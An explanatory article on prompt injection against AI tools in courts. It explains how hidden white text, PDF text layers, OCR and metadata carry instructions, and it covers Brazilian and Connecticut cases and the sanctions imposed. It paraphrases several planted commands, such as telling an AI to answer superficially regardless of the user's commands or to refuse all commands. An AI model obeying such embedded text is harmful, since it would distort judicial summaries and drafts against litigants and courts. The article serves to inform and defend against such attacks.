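# Prompt injection against AI tools used in courts and adjudication

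## What is prompt injection, and how could it reach a court?

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. A language model is an AI system that reads and produces text and can follow requests written in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The planted instruction is the text that carries the attack, whether or not a person can see it.

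In 2026, judges in Brazil and in the US state of Connecticut found planted instructions in filings and sanctioned the people responsible. On 9 June, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, unanimously approved technical recommendations on prompt injection, *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026). Courts are an unusual target because they have to accept documents from people who want a particular result, and a growing number of courts pass those documents to software before a judge reads them.

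### Instructions and documents in one stream

Suppose a clerk asks an AI tool to summarise a petition. The software around the model assembles an input that starts with the operator's standing instructions, followed by the clerk's request and then the text of the petition. The standing instructions might tell the model that it assists a court, should summarise neutrally and should give page numbers. The model processes the whole input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it.

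Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the marks are tokens in the same sequence, and the preference for the operator is a learned tendency, so it can fail. When it fails, a sentence in the petition affects the answer as if the operator had written it. The CNJ says this mixing of instructions and data distinguishes prompt injection from older security flaws. It warns that, depending on a system's architecture, the model may treat case material as a command instead of analysing it.

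A legal document such as a petition consists largely of requests to the court: grant the appeal, disregard the other side's expert, order payment. The model has to report those requests without carrying them out. A planted instruction can be worded like the requests around it and differ only in being addressed to the model instead of the court, which makes it hard to identify by wording alone.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model is the attacker, as when a member of the public tells a court's help chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a document that someone else later gives to the model. The clerk in the example above has done nothing wrong and may never learn what the petition contained.

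The indirect form matters most for courts, since litigants normally have no access to the judge's software but have the right to file papers. Preventing people from typing commands into the software does little to stop it. MARIA, the drafting system of Brazil's Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), has no chat window and processes documents without any intervention by the user, according to a 2025 description quoted in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026). A petition processed by such a system can still contain a hostile command.

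### The page and the text layer

A planted instruction can be visible, but most of those that have alarmed judges were invisible. A PDF can hide text because it can store the page's appearance separately from a text layer of machine-readable characters. In a scanned filing, the page is an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) creates the text layer by converting that image into text. A person sees the page, while a search tool or a language model usually processes the text layer, and the two don't have to match. The file can contain characters that are too small or too pale for a reader to notice, or that lie outside the visible area of the page.

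Scott Schlegel, a judge on a Louisiana appeals court, warned his colleagues about hidden instructions in filings before any of the 2026 cases. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) dates his warning to November 2025. He had read about academics who appeared to be using white text to game automated review, and wondered whether litigants would try the same once judges and clerks began to summarise filings with generative AI. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel observed that judges trust what they can see, yet the court's system may be ingesting one document while the judge reads another. A tool without constraints might not distinguish directions in a court's standing order from directions that a bad actor had buried in a brief, so one party could guide the court's tool with words that the judge never sees.

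He called it a thought exercise, said he was no expert in AI security, and acknowledged that vendors might already strip hidden layers by default, which would ease the worry. People have since put such text in court filings. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, the Connecticut case, the filing contained what Schlegel later described as two different messages, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a Filing Says One Thing to the Judge*. Whether a court's tool would obey such text varies by model. Lawyers who tried it found that some models quickly pointed out the hidden text and others did not, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). The Connecticut case doesn't show whether a court's tool would obey, because the court does not use AI to process documents, as the judge noted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal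 Filing*.

Hidden text also has innocent causes. The OCR layer behind a scanned page is invisible by design, and Schlegel cites failed redactions and leftover boilerplate as older examples of text that surprised people who had looked only at the page. A mismatch between the page and its text layer is a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself prove anything about intent.

The text layer is only one of the places where an instruction can sit. The CNJ also lists the body of the petition, attached documents, comments, metadata (the information about a file that travels inside it, such as its title or author), images that go through OCR, and the knowledge bases that some tools consult before answering. These differ in ways that matter for a court:

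- An instruction in the body text is open to any reader, but in a file of several hundred pages there may be no reader.
- An instruction inside an image may not exist as text when the party files the document. It becomes text when the court's own OCR runs.
- A poisoned knowledge base can outlast the case that introduced it, because the tool may retrieve the same material while working on somebody else's dispute.

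### From upload to the judge's desk

A planted instruction could have different effects depending on where in the court's workflow a model reads it. An example is a sixty-page appeal with annexes, filed electronically in a court that uses AI at every stage. Few courts use AI this widely, but following the appeal through every stage shows where an instruction could reach a model.

The first stage is document intake, which extracts, checks and labels a file's content before it reaches a model. If the extraction software keeps the characters but drops their size, colour and position, the model receives only plain text and cannot detect that a sentence was invisible to a judge reading the page.

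The next step is sorting, in which a tool may assign the appeal to a class and subject, check whether it meets formal requirements, or estimate its urgency. Schlegel imagined an automated review that approves a defective filing because of an invisible instruction, and a case that moves to the front of the queue because hidden text labels it urgent. A false priority makes litigants in other cases wait longer, and they have no means of finding out why. Sorting has considerable influence in a court with a heavy caseload. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for questions of federal statute, received a record 508,666 cases in 2025, more than 15,000 for each of its 33 judges, according to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026).

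The appeal then goes to a model for a summary, which the CNJ foresees could be distorted or omit relevant arguments. Omission seems more troubling, because a false statement may conflict with something else in the file, while a missing argument leaves nothing in the summary to question. According to the CNJ, a summary may look formally impartial and still carry the effect of a hidden instruction. Suppose the appeal raises a weak argument about the merits, and the respondent's answer raises a strong one about a missed deadline. A summary that describes the merits accurately but leaves out the deadline contains no error that a reader could spot without opening the answer.

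The next step is search, in which the tool may look for precedents, similar pending cases, or passages in the file that bear on a question. A manipulated search could omit an unfavourable precedent or put the appeal in the wrong group of cases. Wrong grouping is of some concern in Brazil, where courts handle repetitive disputes in bulk. In May 2026, the STJ's technology commission discussed automating the grouping of cases by theme (STJ, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação*, 2026).

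Finally, a model drafts a report of the proceedings, a headnote or perhaps a proposed decision. Itabira Online, a Brazilian news site, reported that rules the CNJ approved in February 2025 allow generative AI to draft decisions if the judge checks and revises them. A planted instruction could tilt the draft towards one side's argument or produce a conclusion that the case file does not support.

These stages use one another's output. If the drafting tool works from the summary, an instruction that altered the summary can also affect the draft, even if the drafting tool never opened the appeal. The judge then receives a summary, precedents and a draft that agree with each other because they share a source. The judge still decides the case, but the CNJ acknowledges that such outputs influence which information is selected and how the people working on a case organise it in their minds. It also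 identifies the "silent" manipulation of routine work as a risk in addition to plain wrong answers.

### The tools now in use

Brazil has the best-documented court AI tools. Its courts had registered 147 AI systems on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for recording and governing them, according to a 2024 CNJ report cited by Burgos. Not all of these are open to prompt injection. Victor, which the STF began developing in 2018 to sort appeals, cut a 44-minute task to five seconds, but it is an older type of software that assigns labels and does not follow written requests. A deceptive document might still fool it by other means. Prompt injection is a risk with generative tools, which are now common. In a 2025 survey of Brazil's labour courts that the regional labour court TRT-14 published, 14 of 26 AI initiatives were generative, though most of the 26 were still in development.

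Galileu is the tool that produced the alert in the Brazilian case, at the labour court of Parauapebas in the state of Pará. The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul (TRT-4) developed it, and the council that supervises the labour courts adopted it nationally. All of Brazil's labour courts use it to help judges and staff draft rulings, according to Marques's *Prompt injection*. Its use is still spreading within the courts. TRT-4's *Treinamento Galileu 2º Grau* (2026) offered 400 places on a June course for appeal-level staff, judges and interns. Because the courts share the tool, any improvement to its security protects all of them, but a weakness also exposes all of them. The CNJ raises the latter concern about shared platforms in general.

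The STJ's main system is Logos, which the court built to analyse case documents and draft judicial texts. The STJ has trained more than 1,100 staff in AI and encourages chambers to share the commands they write for Logos, so the operator's instructions come partly from judges and clerks and differ between offices. A separate AI tool for deciding whether appeals are admissible received its last functions in June 2026. The STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026) records that by August the court was using its new AI hardware to analyse prompt injection, among other tasks, and that its technology commission had asked for proposals to extend Logos to more administrative offices.

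The STF launched MARIA on 16 December 2024. Burgos reproduces a list of its five functions. MARIA suggests case reports for extraordinary appeals and headnotes for opinions and decisions. For *reclamações* (complaints that a lower body has disregarded the court's authority), it extracts information from the initial petitions, suggests reports and retrieves precedents. In 2025 the court added text revision and a unified search for precedents.

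MARIA's functions are not equally exposed to prompt injection, so their risks need to be assessed separately. MARIA writes headnotes from the leading opinion, which a judge of the court wrote, so a litigant's planted instruction would first have to make it into that opinion. But when MARIA extracts information from an initial petition, it works directly on a party's text. The public record does not allow a more precise assessment because, as Burgos notes, the STF has not published the technical details of the system's architecture.

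Official inventories probably understate courts' exposure to prompt injection. Macedo's University of Brasília dissertation finds that Brazilian courts depend heavily on private products such as GPT-4 and Copilot. After discussing a press report about hidden commands in May, the STJ commission stressed the need for rules on using external AI tools. A clerk who pastes a petition into a commercial chatbot bypasses any checks built into the court's own system.

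Much less information is available about courts outside Brazil. Techdirt says that courts are increasingly adopting AI summarising tools, and supports this with a link to a March 2026 *Los Angeles Times* report on a pilot programme in the Los Angeles County courts. According to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, American courts are adopting varied approaches to AI-assisted review and drafting, and do not always make them public. A litigant in the United States may therefore be unable to find out whether a model will read a filing. This uncertainty may deter some people from planting instructions, but it also means that an opponent cannot tell whether planted instructions posed any risk.

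### The other side's lawyers

The opposing party also receives the filing, and its lawyers may use AI to summarise it, look for weak points or draft a reply. Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino, in *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, describe generative AI as everyday infrastructure of legal practice, including the drafting of pleadings. In their title, Lee and Wood call the court injection harmless and lawyers' own research tools the real problem.

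The wording of the Parauapebas instruction makes this more than a theoretical possibility. The text told an AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, according to the court statement that appears in English in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The statement treats the text as an attempt to manipulate Galileu, and whoever wrote it may have had the court in mind. But as worded, the instruction fits a defence lawyer's drafting tool better, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job, not the judge's.

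If that reading is right, the harm could occur before any court tool opens the file. The defendant's lawyer would submit a weak reply, and the judge would see an argument that nobody had seriously disputed, even though all the court's systems had worked properly. Screening at intake would protect the defendant only if the court ran it before the petition went out and warned the other side. Holland & Hart therefore advises litigators to inspect opposing filings themselves, including the extracted text, the metadata and the PDF text layer.

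## What have Brazilian courts found, and how have they punished it?

### The Parauapebas judgment

The defendant in the Parauapebas case did not answer the claim or come to the hearing, so there was no defence lawyer for the planted instruction to mislead. The case, no. 0001062-55.2025.5.08.0130, was an ordinary labour dispute. A worker said he had spent three years in unregistered employment, in two different jobs, for R$5,000 a month plus commission. He asked the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas to recognise the employment and award him severance pay, overtime and a hazard supplement. The claim's stated value was R$842,500.87.

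On 12 May 2026, Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior upheld the worker's claim in part but fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of its value, about R$84,250, because their petition contained an instruction in white text on a white background. They are jointly liable for the fine, which goes to the federal government. The judge also reported them to the Pará section of the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil (OAB), the Brazilian bar association, and to the regional labour court's internal oversight office. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the judgment the first public precedent in Brazil for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. Lerer, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, believes no court anywhere had done so before. Neither mentions an appeal.

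The hidden text instructed the AI system to give a superficial reply regardless of the user's commands. This is strong evidence of intent, because it shows that whoever wrote the text knew the system would also receive someone else's instructions and wanted to override them.

Accounts differ on who found the text. Marques credits Galileu, the labour courts' drafting tool. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar and quotes the judgment at length, writes that the court noticed irregularities while examining the petition and exposed the words by changing the font colour. Lerer writes that something came up when Galileu processed the petition, and a court clerk then changed the colour. Since Sagin and Lerer agree that the court exposed the words by changing the colour, a person probably uncovered them. Galileu may have led that person to look, but the case is weak evidence that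 the tool can recognise a planted instruction unaided. Sagin found no public documentation of automatic filters for hidden text in Brazilian court systems.

The judge fined the lawyers and not their client, reasoning that only a lawyer may draft an initial petition and that a worker has neither the technical knowledge nor access to the drafting. As Lerer summarises the argument, whoever planted the text had to know that the court used AI, know how prompt injection works and have access to the draft. The argument is persuasive about the client, but it does not establish which of the two lawyers planted the text or whether both knew. The judge did not need to find out because he fined them jointly.

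The judge also held that the violation is complete once the lawyer files the document, whether or not a model reads it or follows its instructions. A court therefore does not have to prove what its software did with a petition, which could be hard to reconstruct and might require the court to disclose how the software works. The law allowed a penalty of up to 20%, or about R$168,500, and he set it at half that. He weighed the gravity of the conduct and the need to deter others against the absence of harm, since the defendant had filed no reply that the text could have weakened.

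DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reported on 15 October that the judgment had become a reference in a case in the United States.

### From São Paulo to Bahia

The next case to reach the press was in São Paulo, where the 2nd Civil Court of the central courthouse found hidden instructions in an initial petition against a bank and ordered the lawyer to explain them. The news appeared on 21 May, according to *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026), a proposal that the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' association, prepare an opinion on the subject. The proposal doesn't state what the hidden text was meant to do or how the case ended. An order to explain is not a sanction, but it has an advantage over an immediate fine because the person who signed a petition may not have prepared the file.

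The press report that the STJ's technology commission discussed on 13 May was probably about Parauapebas. The minutes do not name the case, but the fine was in the news at the time. At least one attempt in the STJ's own docket has since become public. A petition in a murder case included an instruction for any AI reading it to interpret it in a way that accepted the defence's arguments. The matter went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026), which mentions no fine in this case.

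On 9 June, BBC News Brasil published a survey of cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026). The headline quoted someone calling the cases only the tip of the iceberg. The CNJ's recommendations on prompt injection are dated the same day.

The Paraíba fines became public later that month. Judge Philippe Guimarães Padilha Vilar, of the 5th Mixed Court in the town of Sousa, identified hidden commands in a petition and fined the lawyer a total of R$32,800, as PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reported on 19 June. He also ordered that the OAB be notified. The lawyer asked Onaldo Queiroga, a judge of the state's appeal court, to suspend the decision urgently. Queiroga refused, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026), whose headline refers to "signs"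 of AI manipulation. His refusal is the only known appellate response to one of these fines, and it did not decide whether the penalty was lawful.

The Rondônia section of the OAB, Brazil's bar association, took the most drastic step. In June it barred a lawyer from practising while it investigated hidden commands that a court in the state had described in a public decision. The section's president, Márcio Nogueira, acted on his own initiative, before the court's formal notice had arrived. He relied on a general precautionary power that the OAB's Federal Council recognises in section presidents in exceptionally grave situations. The section's council still had to confirm the measure, Rondônia Dinâmica reported. Nogueira insisted that the bar was judging the alleged use of hidden mechanisms to interfere with a judicial decision, not the use of AI by lawyers, which he favours.

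The suspension is provisional, and the lawyer keeps the right to a full defence. But it took effect at the start of the disciplinary process, and a lawyer who cannot practise may lose more than R$84,250. The bar cited the wide publicity around the case as one reason for the suspension. Publicity may justify acting quickly, but it has no bearing on whether the lawyer planted the text.

A case from the Bahia labour court followed in July. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* reports that a lawyer in Salvador hid a prompt in a document to influence Galileu, that Galileu detected it, and that the court imposed fines and called for further investigation. If that is right, Bahia is a better example than Parauapebas of a court tool catching an attack on itself. However, the OECD entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, and it may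 credit Galileu with detecting a prompt that the court found while using the tool, as some coverage of Parauapebas did.

### Two cases at the Supremo Tribunal Federal

The STF announced in September that it had detected prompt injection for the first time. The case was an appeal over a post in the Minas Gerais prosecution service in Congonhas. A Black civil servant had obtained the post through a racial quota, ahead of a candidate from the general list. The Minas Gerais courts annulled her appointment. They held that the vacancy had originally belonged to candidates with disabilities, that none had qualified in Congonhas, and that the competition's rules then gave the post to the general list. Her lawyer appealed to the STF.

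The court's technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin's chambers to hidden text in one of the lawyer's filings. According to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026), the court's IT staff had built a tool to spot malicious interference, and it detected the text. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the newspaper *Gazeta do Povo* checked the filing and confirmed two identical hidden passages. The passages set out the arguments for the appeal in more than 400 words and suggested how the case should end.

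Unlike the text in Parauapebas, which tried to spoil somebody's work, most of what the STF found was advocacy, and the lawyer could have included much of it visibly without breaking any rule. Hiding it was misconduct because the other side cannot answer an argument it cannot see, and the judge cannot weigh it, even though it may influence a summary the judge reads.

The lawyer admitted what he had done, called it improper, and took personal responsibility. He said that he had acted in distress because the lower courts had not examined his point, and that his client had known nothing about it.

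The First Panel, one of the STF's two smaller benches, began voting online on 25 September. That day, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also sent the matter to the OAB and to the Ministério Público Federal (MPF), the federal prosecution service, and said that he does not use AI to analyse cases. The panel was still deciding the case, so the two votes were not its judgment, although Peixoto (2026), in *STF identifica primeira tentativa de fraude processual com IA*, presents the fine as Zanin's act.

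Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 on 30 September, this time in a decision of his own. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when a crowd invaded the buildings of Brazil's Congress, presidency and Supreme Court. His filing contained a hidden instruction for an AI system to refuse all commands given to GPT (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). The STF's technical staff found it. In the same decision, Moraes ordered the defendant to begin complying at once with his non-prosecution agreement with the Prosecutor General's office.

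Moraes held that the command went beyond the regular use of AI tools, according to Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"* (2026). He wrote that inserting hidden commands to influence judicial decisions, or to get round generative AI models, is plainly an act against the dignity of justice. He referred the lawyer to the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) for discipline and to the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) for possible crimes.

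The facts are less clear than in the quota case. The text did not ask for a result that favoured the defendant, and if a model had obeyed it, the tool would most likely have refused to work. Pontes reports that the technical staff called the text a possible attempt to evade safety mechanisms or override the official system's instructions. Freitas and Ramalho (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*, describe it without that qualification as an attempt to manipulate the judicial decision. The wording alone supports the staff's more cautious description.

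The lawyer also denied inserting the text. He said a colleague had handed him the finished petition and he had only filed it. He told Freitas and Ramalho that in a firm as large as his, nobody could establish who wrote a given passage, and that he would appeal. By signing the petition he took responsibility for it, which may be enough for a procedural fine. A criminal court would need proof that he knew about the text, and his signature is weak evidence of that. None of the press accounts explains how Moraes dealt with the denial.

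A RedeTV! report of 3 November covers the same STF case, not a third one. The lawyer, the R$5,000 fine, the 8 January proceedings and the hidden text all match. The story was back in the news because *Fantástico*, a Sunday television programme, had broadcast an investigation on 1 November. By then the lawyer had filed his appeal, and he repeated that he had not known about the command.

### The law the judges applied

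None of these judges waited for a law on prompt injection. They applied rules written for older kinds of misconduct, which fit it unevenly.

The Parauapebas fine and Moraes's fine were both for an act against the dignity of justice (*ato atentatório à dignidade da justiça*), roughly the Brazilian counterpart of contempt. Article 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets duties for everyone who takes part in a case, and for some breaches a judge may impose a fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim. The Parauapebas judge combined article 77 with article 5, which sets a general duty of good faith, and with a labour code provision that lets labour courts apply civil procedure rules. Moraes named three duties: to state the facts truthfully, not to obstruct the execution of judicial decisions, and not to unlawfully alter the state of the thing in dispute.

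Only breaches of the second and third of those duties can lead to the fine under the code, so a false statement of fact is not enough by itself. Hidden text in an initial petition does not fit easily under either duty, because there is no decision yet to obstruct and the text does not change the thing in dispute (a set of unpaid wages, say). A judge can respond that corrupting a tool that helps to prepare a decision obstructs that decision in advance. That is a reasonable extension of the rule, but a higher court could reject it.

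Bad-faith litigation (*litigância de má-fé*), under article 80, is an easier fit. According to Sagin, its consequences are a fine of up to 10% of the value of the claim, compensation for the other side's losses, and legal fees. The CIJMG's guidance for judges in Minas Gerais, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), classifies hidden prompts as bad-faith litigation in its title. The state courts of Acre adopted that guidance in July through the CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026). Compensation would matter most if a defendant's AI tool followed instructions like those in the Parauapebas text, because a fine paid to the government would not cover the defendant's loss.

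A decision may be open to challenge if a planted instruction influenced it. Article 489 obliges judges to give adequate reasons, and Sagin suggests that proof of significant manipulation would allow an argument for annulling the decision. No reported Brazilian case has tested this, and proof would be hard to obtain because a party would need to know what the court's tool had produced and how far the judge had relied on it.

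The criminal law is the least certain of the routes. Article 347 of the Penal Code punishes procedural fraud with three months to two years of detention and a fine. It covers a person who, while a case is pending, artfully changes the state of a place, a thing or a person in order to mislead the judge or an expert. A classic example would be rearranging an accident scene before the expert arrives. Prosecutors would have to show that a petition is a "thing" whose state the lawyer changed, although the lawyer created it with the text already inside. They would also have to show that the lawyer meant to mislead the judge, although the text was addressed to a machine. The second difficulty seems smaller, since whoever corrupts a summary usually does so because a judge will read it. Sagin says that applying article 347 is controversial and depends on proof of intent, and adds that some lawyers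 discuss a form of fraud charge for extreme cases in which the author obtains money. Zanin and Moraes both referred the question to the MPF, but a referral is only a request to examine the facts and does not show that a crime took place.

Bar discipline fits this conduct most easily. The OAB's code of ethics requires loyalty in proceedings, truthfulness and respect for institutions, and hidden instructions breach all three on any reading. The OAB's Federal Council has had a recommendation on the ethical use of AI since November 2024. Sagin also cites a ruling by the São Paulo bar's ethics tribunal that law firm partners must ensure full review of AI output produced by the lawyers under them. That ruling concerned AI-generated work, not planted text, but if disciplinary bodies extend it to everything that leaves a firm, lawyers will have a much weaker defence in saying that a colleague gave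 them the finished document.

### Who may fine a lawyer?

The fine at Parauapebas is open to a serious objection under article 77. Paragraph 2 provides for the fine of up to 20%, but paragraph 6 exempts lawyers from the penalties in paragraphs 2 to 5 and leaves their professional body, the OAB, to investigate any disciplinary responsibility. On a plain reading, the judge could report the two lawyers to the OAB but could not fine them.

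The rule has a good reason behind it. Lawyers sometimes have to accuse a judge of error or bias, and a lawyer who risks a personal fine from that judge has a motive to hold back, which would harm the client.

The judge answered the objection by holding that paragraph 6 protects independence in the legitimate exercise of the profession. A lawyer who stops acting as a participant in the case and becomes "an agent of sabotage of the judicial system" loses that protection, and the court can punish them. On this view, planting a hidden command is not part of defending a client or presenting a case to the court. Sagin finds the reasoning elegant and legally sound.

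The argument has a weakness that Sagin does not discuss. Paragraph 6 exempts lawyers from fines, which only matters when they have done something wrong. If serious wrongdoing removes the exemption, it protects lawyers mainly in the cases where they need it least. The paragraph also explicitly covers misconduct, since it names the body that should deal with it. The judge's other argument, that only lawyers draft petitions, explains why the client should not pay, but it does not settle whether the court or the OAB should make the lawyers pay.

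The judge's argument would be easier to defend if it were limited to an exception to paragraph 6 for concealed tampering. Most misconduct in advocacy is a matter of degree, such as filing too many motions or pressing a weak point too hard, and judges are badly placed to draw the line when they are the target. A concealed instruction to a machine has no acceptable milder form, so a fine for it should not make honest lawyers more timid. The narrower exception would leave the paragraph's purpose intact, but the legislature did not write it.

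The rules on bad-faith litigation do not easily solve this problem either, because the code places that liability on those who litigate as claimant, defendant or intervener. That suggests the client is liable, but in two of the cases the client seems to have been innocent. At Parauapebas the judge found that the worker could not have planted the text, and in the quota case the lawyer said that his client knew nothing. If a court applies paragraph 6 and accepts that the client was innocent, it may have nobody to fine.

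The lawyer would still be punished. The Rondônia bar's suspension was faster than most court sanctions and probably harsher. It is unknown whether other sections of the OAB would do the same, and doubts about their readiness to act may explain why judges prefer to fine the lawyer themselves as well as refer the case to the bar. Doing both exposes the lawyer to two punishments for one act.

In practice, courts have accepted that they have the power to fine. Vilar fined a lawyer in Paraíba, and Queiroga let the fines stand for the time being. Zanin and Moraes voted for a fine in a case before the Supreme Federal Court (STF), and Moraes imposed another alone. Moraes cited duties that bind both parties and their lawyers. Nobody disputes that lawyers have these duties, but paragraph 6 concerns the penalty, and press accounts of the STF cases record no answer to it. In May, the Instituto dos Advogados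 Brasileiros treated the matter as unsettled and listed the limits of lawyers' liability and the OAB's disciplinary competence among its questions for study. The STF could give a reasoned answer when it decides the appeal against Moraes's R$5,000 fine. Until a higher court does so, the Parauapebas judgment, from a court of first instance, remains the fullest published defence of these fines.

Courts also need a common standard for setting the amounts. The two lawyers at Parauapebas owe about 26 times what Zanin and Moraes proposed for a lawyer who had admitted hiding text from the Supreme Court. Most of the gap comes from how the penalties were calculated. A penalty set as a percentage of the claim depends on how much the client asked for, which has little to do with how dangerous the planted instruction was.

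### The attempts nobody found

According to RedeTV!, *Fantástico* counted 83 cases of fraudulent commands that Brazilian courts had identified by the start of November. RedeTV! places these cases in state courts, the STJ and the STF. It does not mention the labour courts, where the Parauapebas and Bahia cases arose, so the total may be higher. The press has described sanctions in only a few cases.

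The figure counts only the attempts that courts discovered, so it depends on how hard they look, and the actual number could be far larger. The STF announced its first case in September, after its staff had built a detection tool, and its second within a week. Lawyers may have just begun to target the court, or the court may have just begun to detect what was already arriving. The announcements are consistent with both explanations. For the same reason, a rise in reported cases after May cannot show whether the Parauapebas fine deterred anyone.

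The detected cases probably over-represent clumsy work too. At Parauapebas, anyone could expose the hidden text by changing the font colour, and its first word was misspelled. Lerer warns that less visible methods exist, and that nobody knows whether litigants use them where courts have no procedure for detecting them. The warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that such attacks are common. People who know how to hide text well may also doubt that it would work.

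None of the reported cases shows a planted instruction changing a court's output. The defendant at Parauapebas filed no reply, and Zanin said he does not use AI to analyse cases. The reported cases are those in which someone noticed the instruction, usually before a tool's output could affect the case.

However, even a successful attempt would leave one trace, the filing itself. Sagin points out that Codex, the CNJ's national repository, held about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents in plain text by 2023, and argues that a future audit would easily find hidden commands there. It would be harder than Sagin suggests, because plain text does not show which words were invisible. An auditor would have to search for suspicious wording and then check the original file. Courts could still run such a search on a random sample of past filings to estimate how common planted instructions are,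 without relying on someone happening to notice one.

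## On what grounds can a United States court punish it?

The only known American case began with a judge who was reading on paper. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025 in the Connecticut Superior Court, the state's main trial court, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to take a required step, and the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he tried again with a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default".

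Judge Walter Spader noticed that this motion and a second document Elliott filed the same day had stretches of white space that Elliott's other filings lacked. White text is invisible on a printout but still takes up room. Spader looked closer and found an instruction for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and work towards undoing the clerk's refusal. The second document contained a shorter version, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026).

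On Friday 31 July, Spader issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why the court should not punish them. The order warned Elliott about concealed text and set a hearing for Tuesday 4 August. Elliott knew about the order. Harris Beach Murtha point out that his own attachments showed he had emailed the defence lawyers about the hearing that Friday afternoon.

He then hid more text, none of it instructing a machine to do anything. One filing contained a nonsensical joke in small white type. On the morning of the hearing he filed two more documents, one with a concealed greeting expressing hope that the reader could not see it and the other with a concealed link to a video. Spader did not click on the link but asked Elliott what it was. Elliott said it led to a Nosferatu video, which 404 Media found was a scene from *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

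At the hearing, Elliott said he had planted the instruction as a "dutiful citizen" auditing the court's AI systems, and that part of it had been copied into the second document by mistake. Some of the court's orders consisted of the single word "DENIED", so he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his papers. When Spader asked why he had kept hiding messages after the warning, Elliott said he had done it as a joke.

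Spader ruled on 6 August. He withdrew Elliott's access to electronic filing, so Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. He imposed no fine and let the lawsuit continue. Elliott may keep using generative AI to prepare his filings if he checks what it produces.

### How the judge reached a sanction

Spader found no decision from Connecticut or any other American court that directly addressed hidden instructions. Connecticut's rule on AI in court filings, adopted only two months earlier, is about checking AI output, and he accepted that its drafters had not considered a litigant who manipulates the input. He therefore turned to duties that existed long before AI.

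One was the good-faith certification under Connecticut's rules of procedure. A person who signs a court paper certifies that they have read it, have good ground to support it and are not filing it to cause delay. Spader found hidden text incompatible with that certification. This is probably the weakest part of his reasoning, because a litigant can have good grounds for a motion and still hide a command in it. The certification concerns the motion's merit and purpose, not a second message inside the file.

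The duty of candour, or honesty towards the court, fits better. Spader started from the premise that what the reader sees is what the filer wrote. A filing addresses both the court and the opponent, and someone who adds a hidden message to change how others read it breaks that premise even if every visible sentence is true. Elliott could have raised the possible use of AI in plain words that everyone could see and answer. Berman reports in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* that Spader took Elliott's hiding of the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose.

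Spader then compared the instruction to an ex parte communication, which is contact with the decision-maker that the other side cannot see or answer. Courts forbid it because a party can correct only what it knows about. Spader extended the idea from the people who decide a case to the tools they rely on, and asked readers to imagine a party arranging for an automated agent to talk secretly to a juror during a trial.

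The comparison is good but inexact in two ways. In ordinary ex parte contact, such as a private letter to the judge, the opponent receives nothing, whereas the defendant in *Elliott* received the same file as the court and could have found the text by looking for it. And a juror decides the case, while a summarising tool only influences someone who does. These differences seem to affect how serious the wrong is more than whether there is a wrong at all. The filer is still counting on the other party having no reason to search the blank parts of a motion for arguments.

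Spader's authority to punish came from the court's inherent power. A court has this power even when no rule or statute grants it, because it could not run its proceedings otherwise. Spader could therefore act although no Connecticut rule mentions planted instructions.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge also cited Brazil's Parauapebas judgment, but only as an illustration, and rested his decision on Connecticut law. The Brazilian site DOL reported that the judgment had become a reference in the United States, which was true only in this limited sense. It could hardly have been more than an illustration, because the Brazilian judge was applying a procedural code that Connecticut does not have, to lawyers who were unlike Elliott. But both judges treated the wrong as complete once the document was filed.

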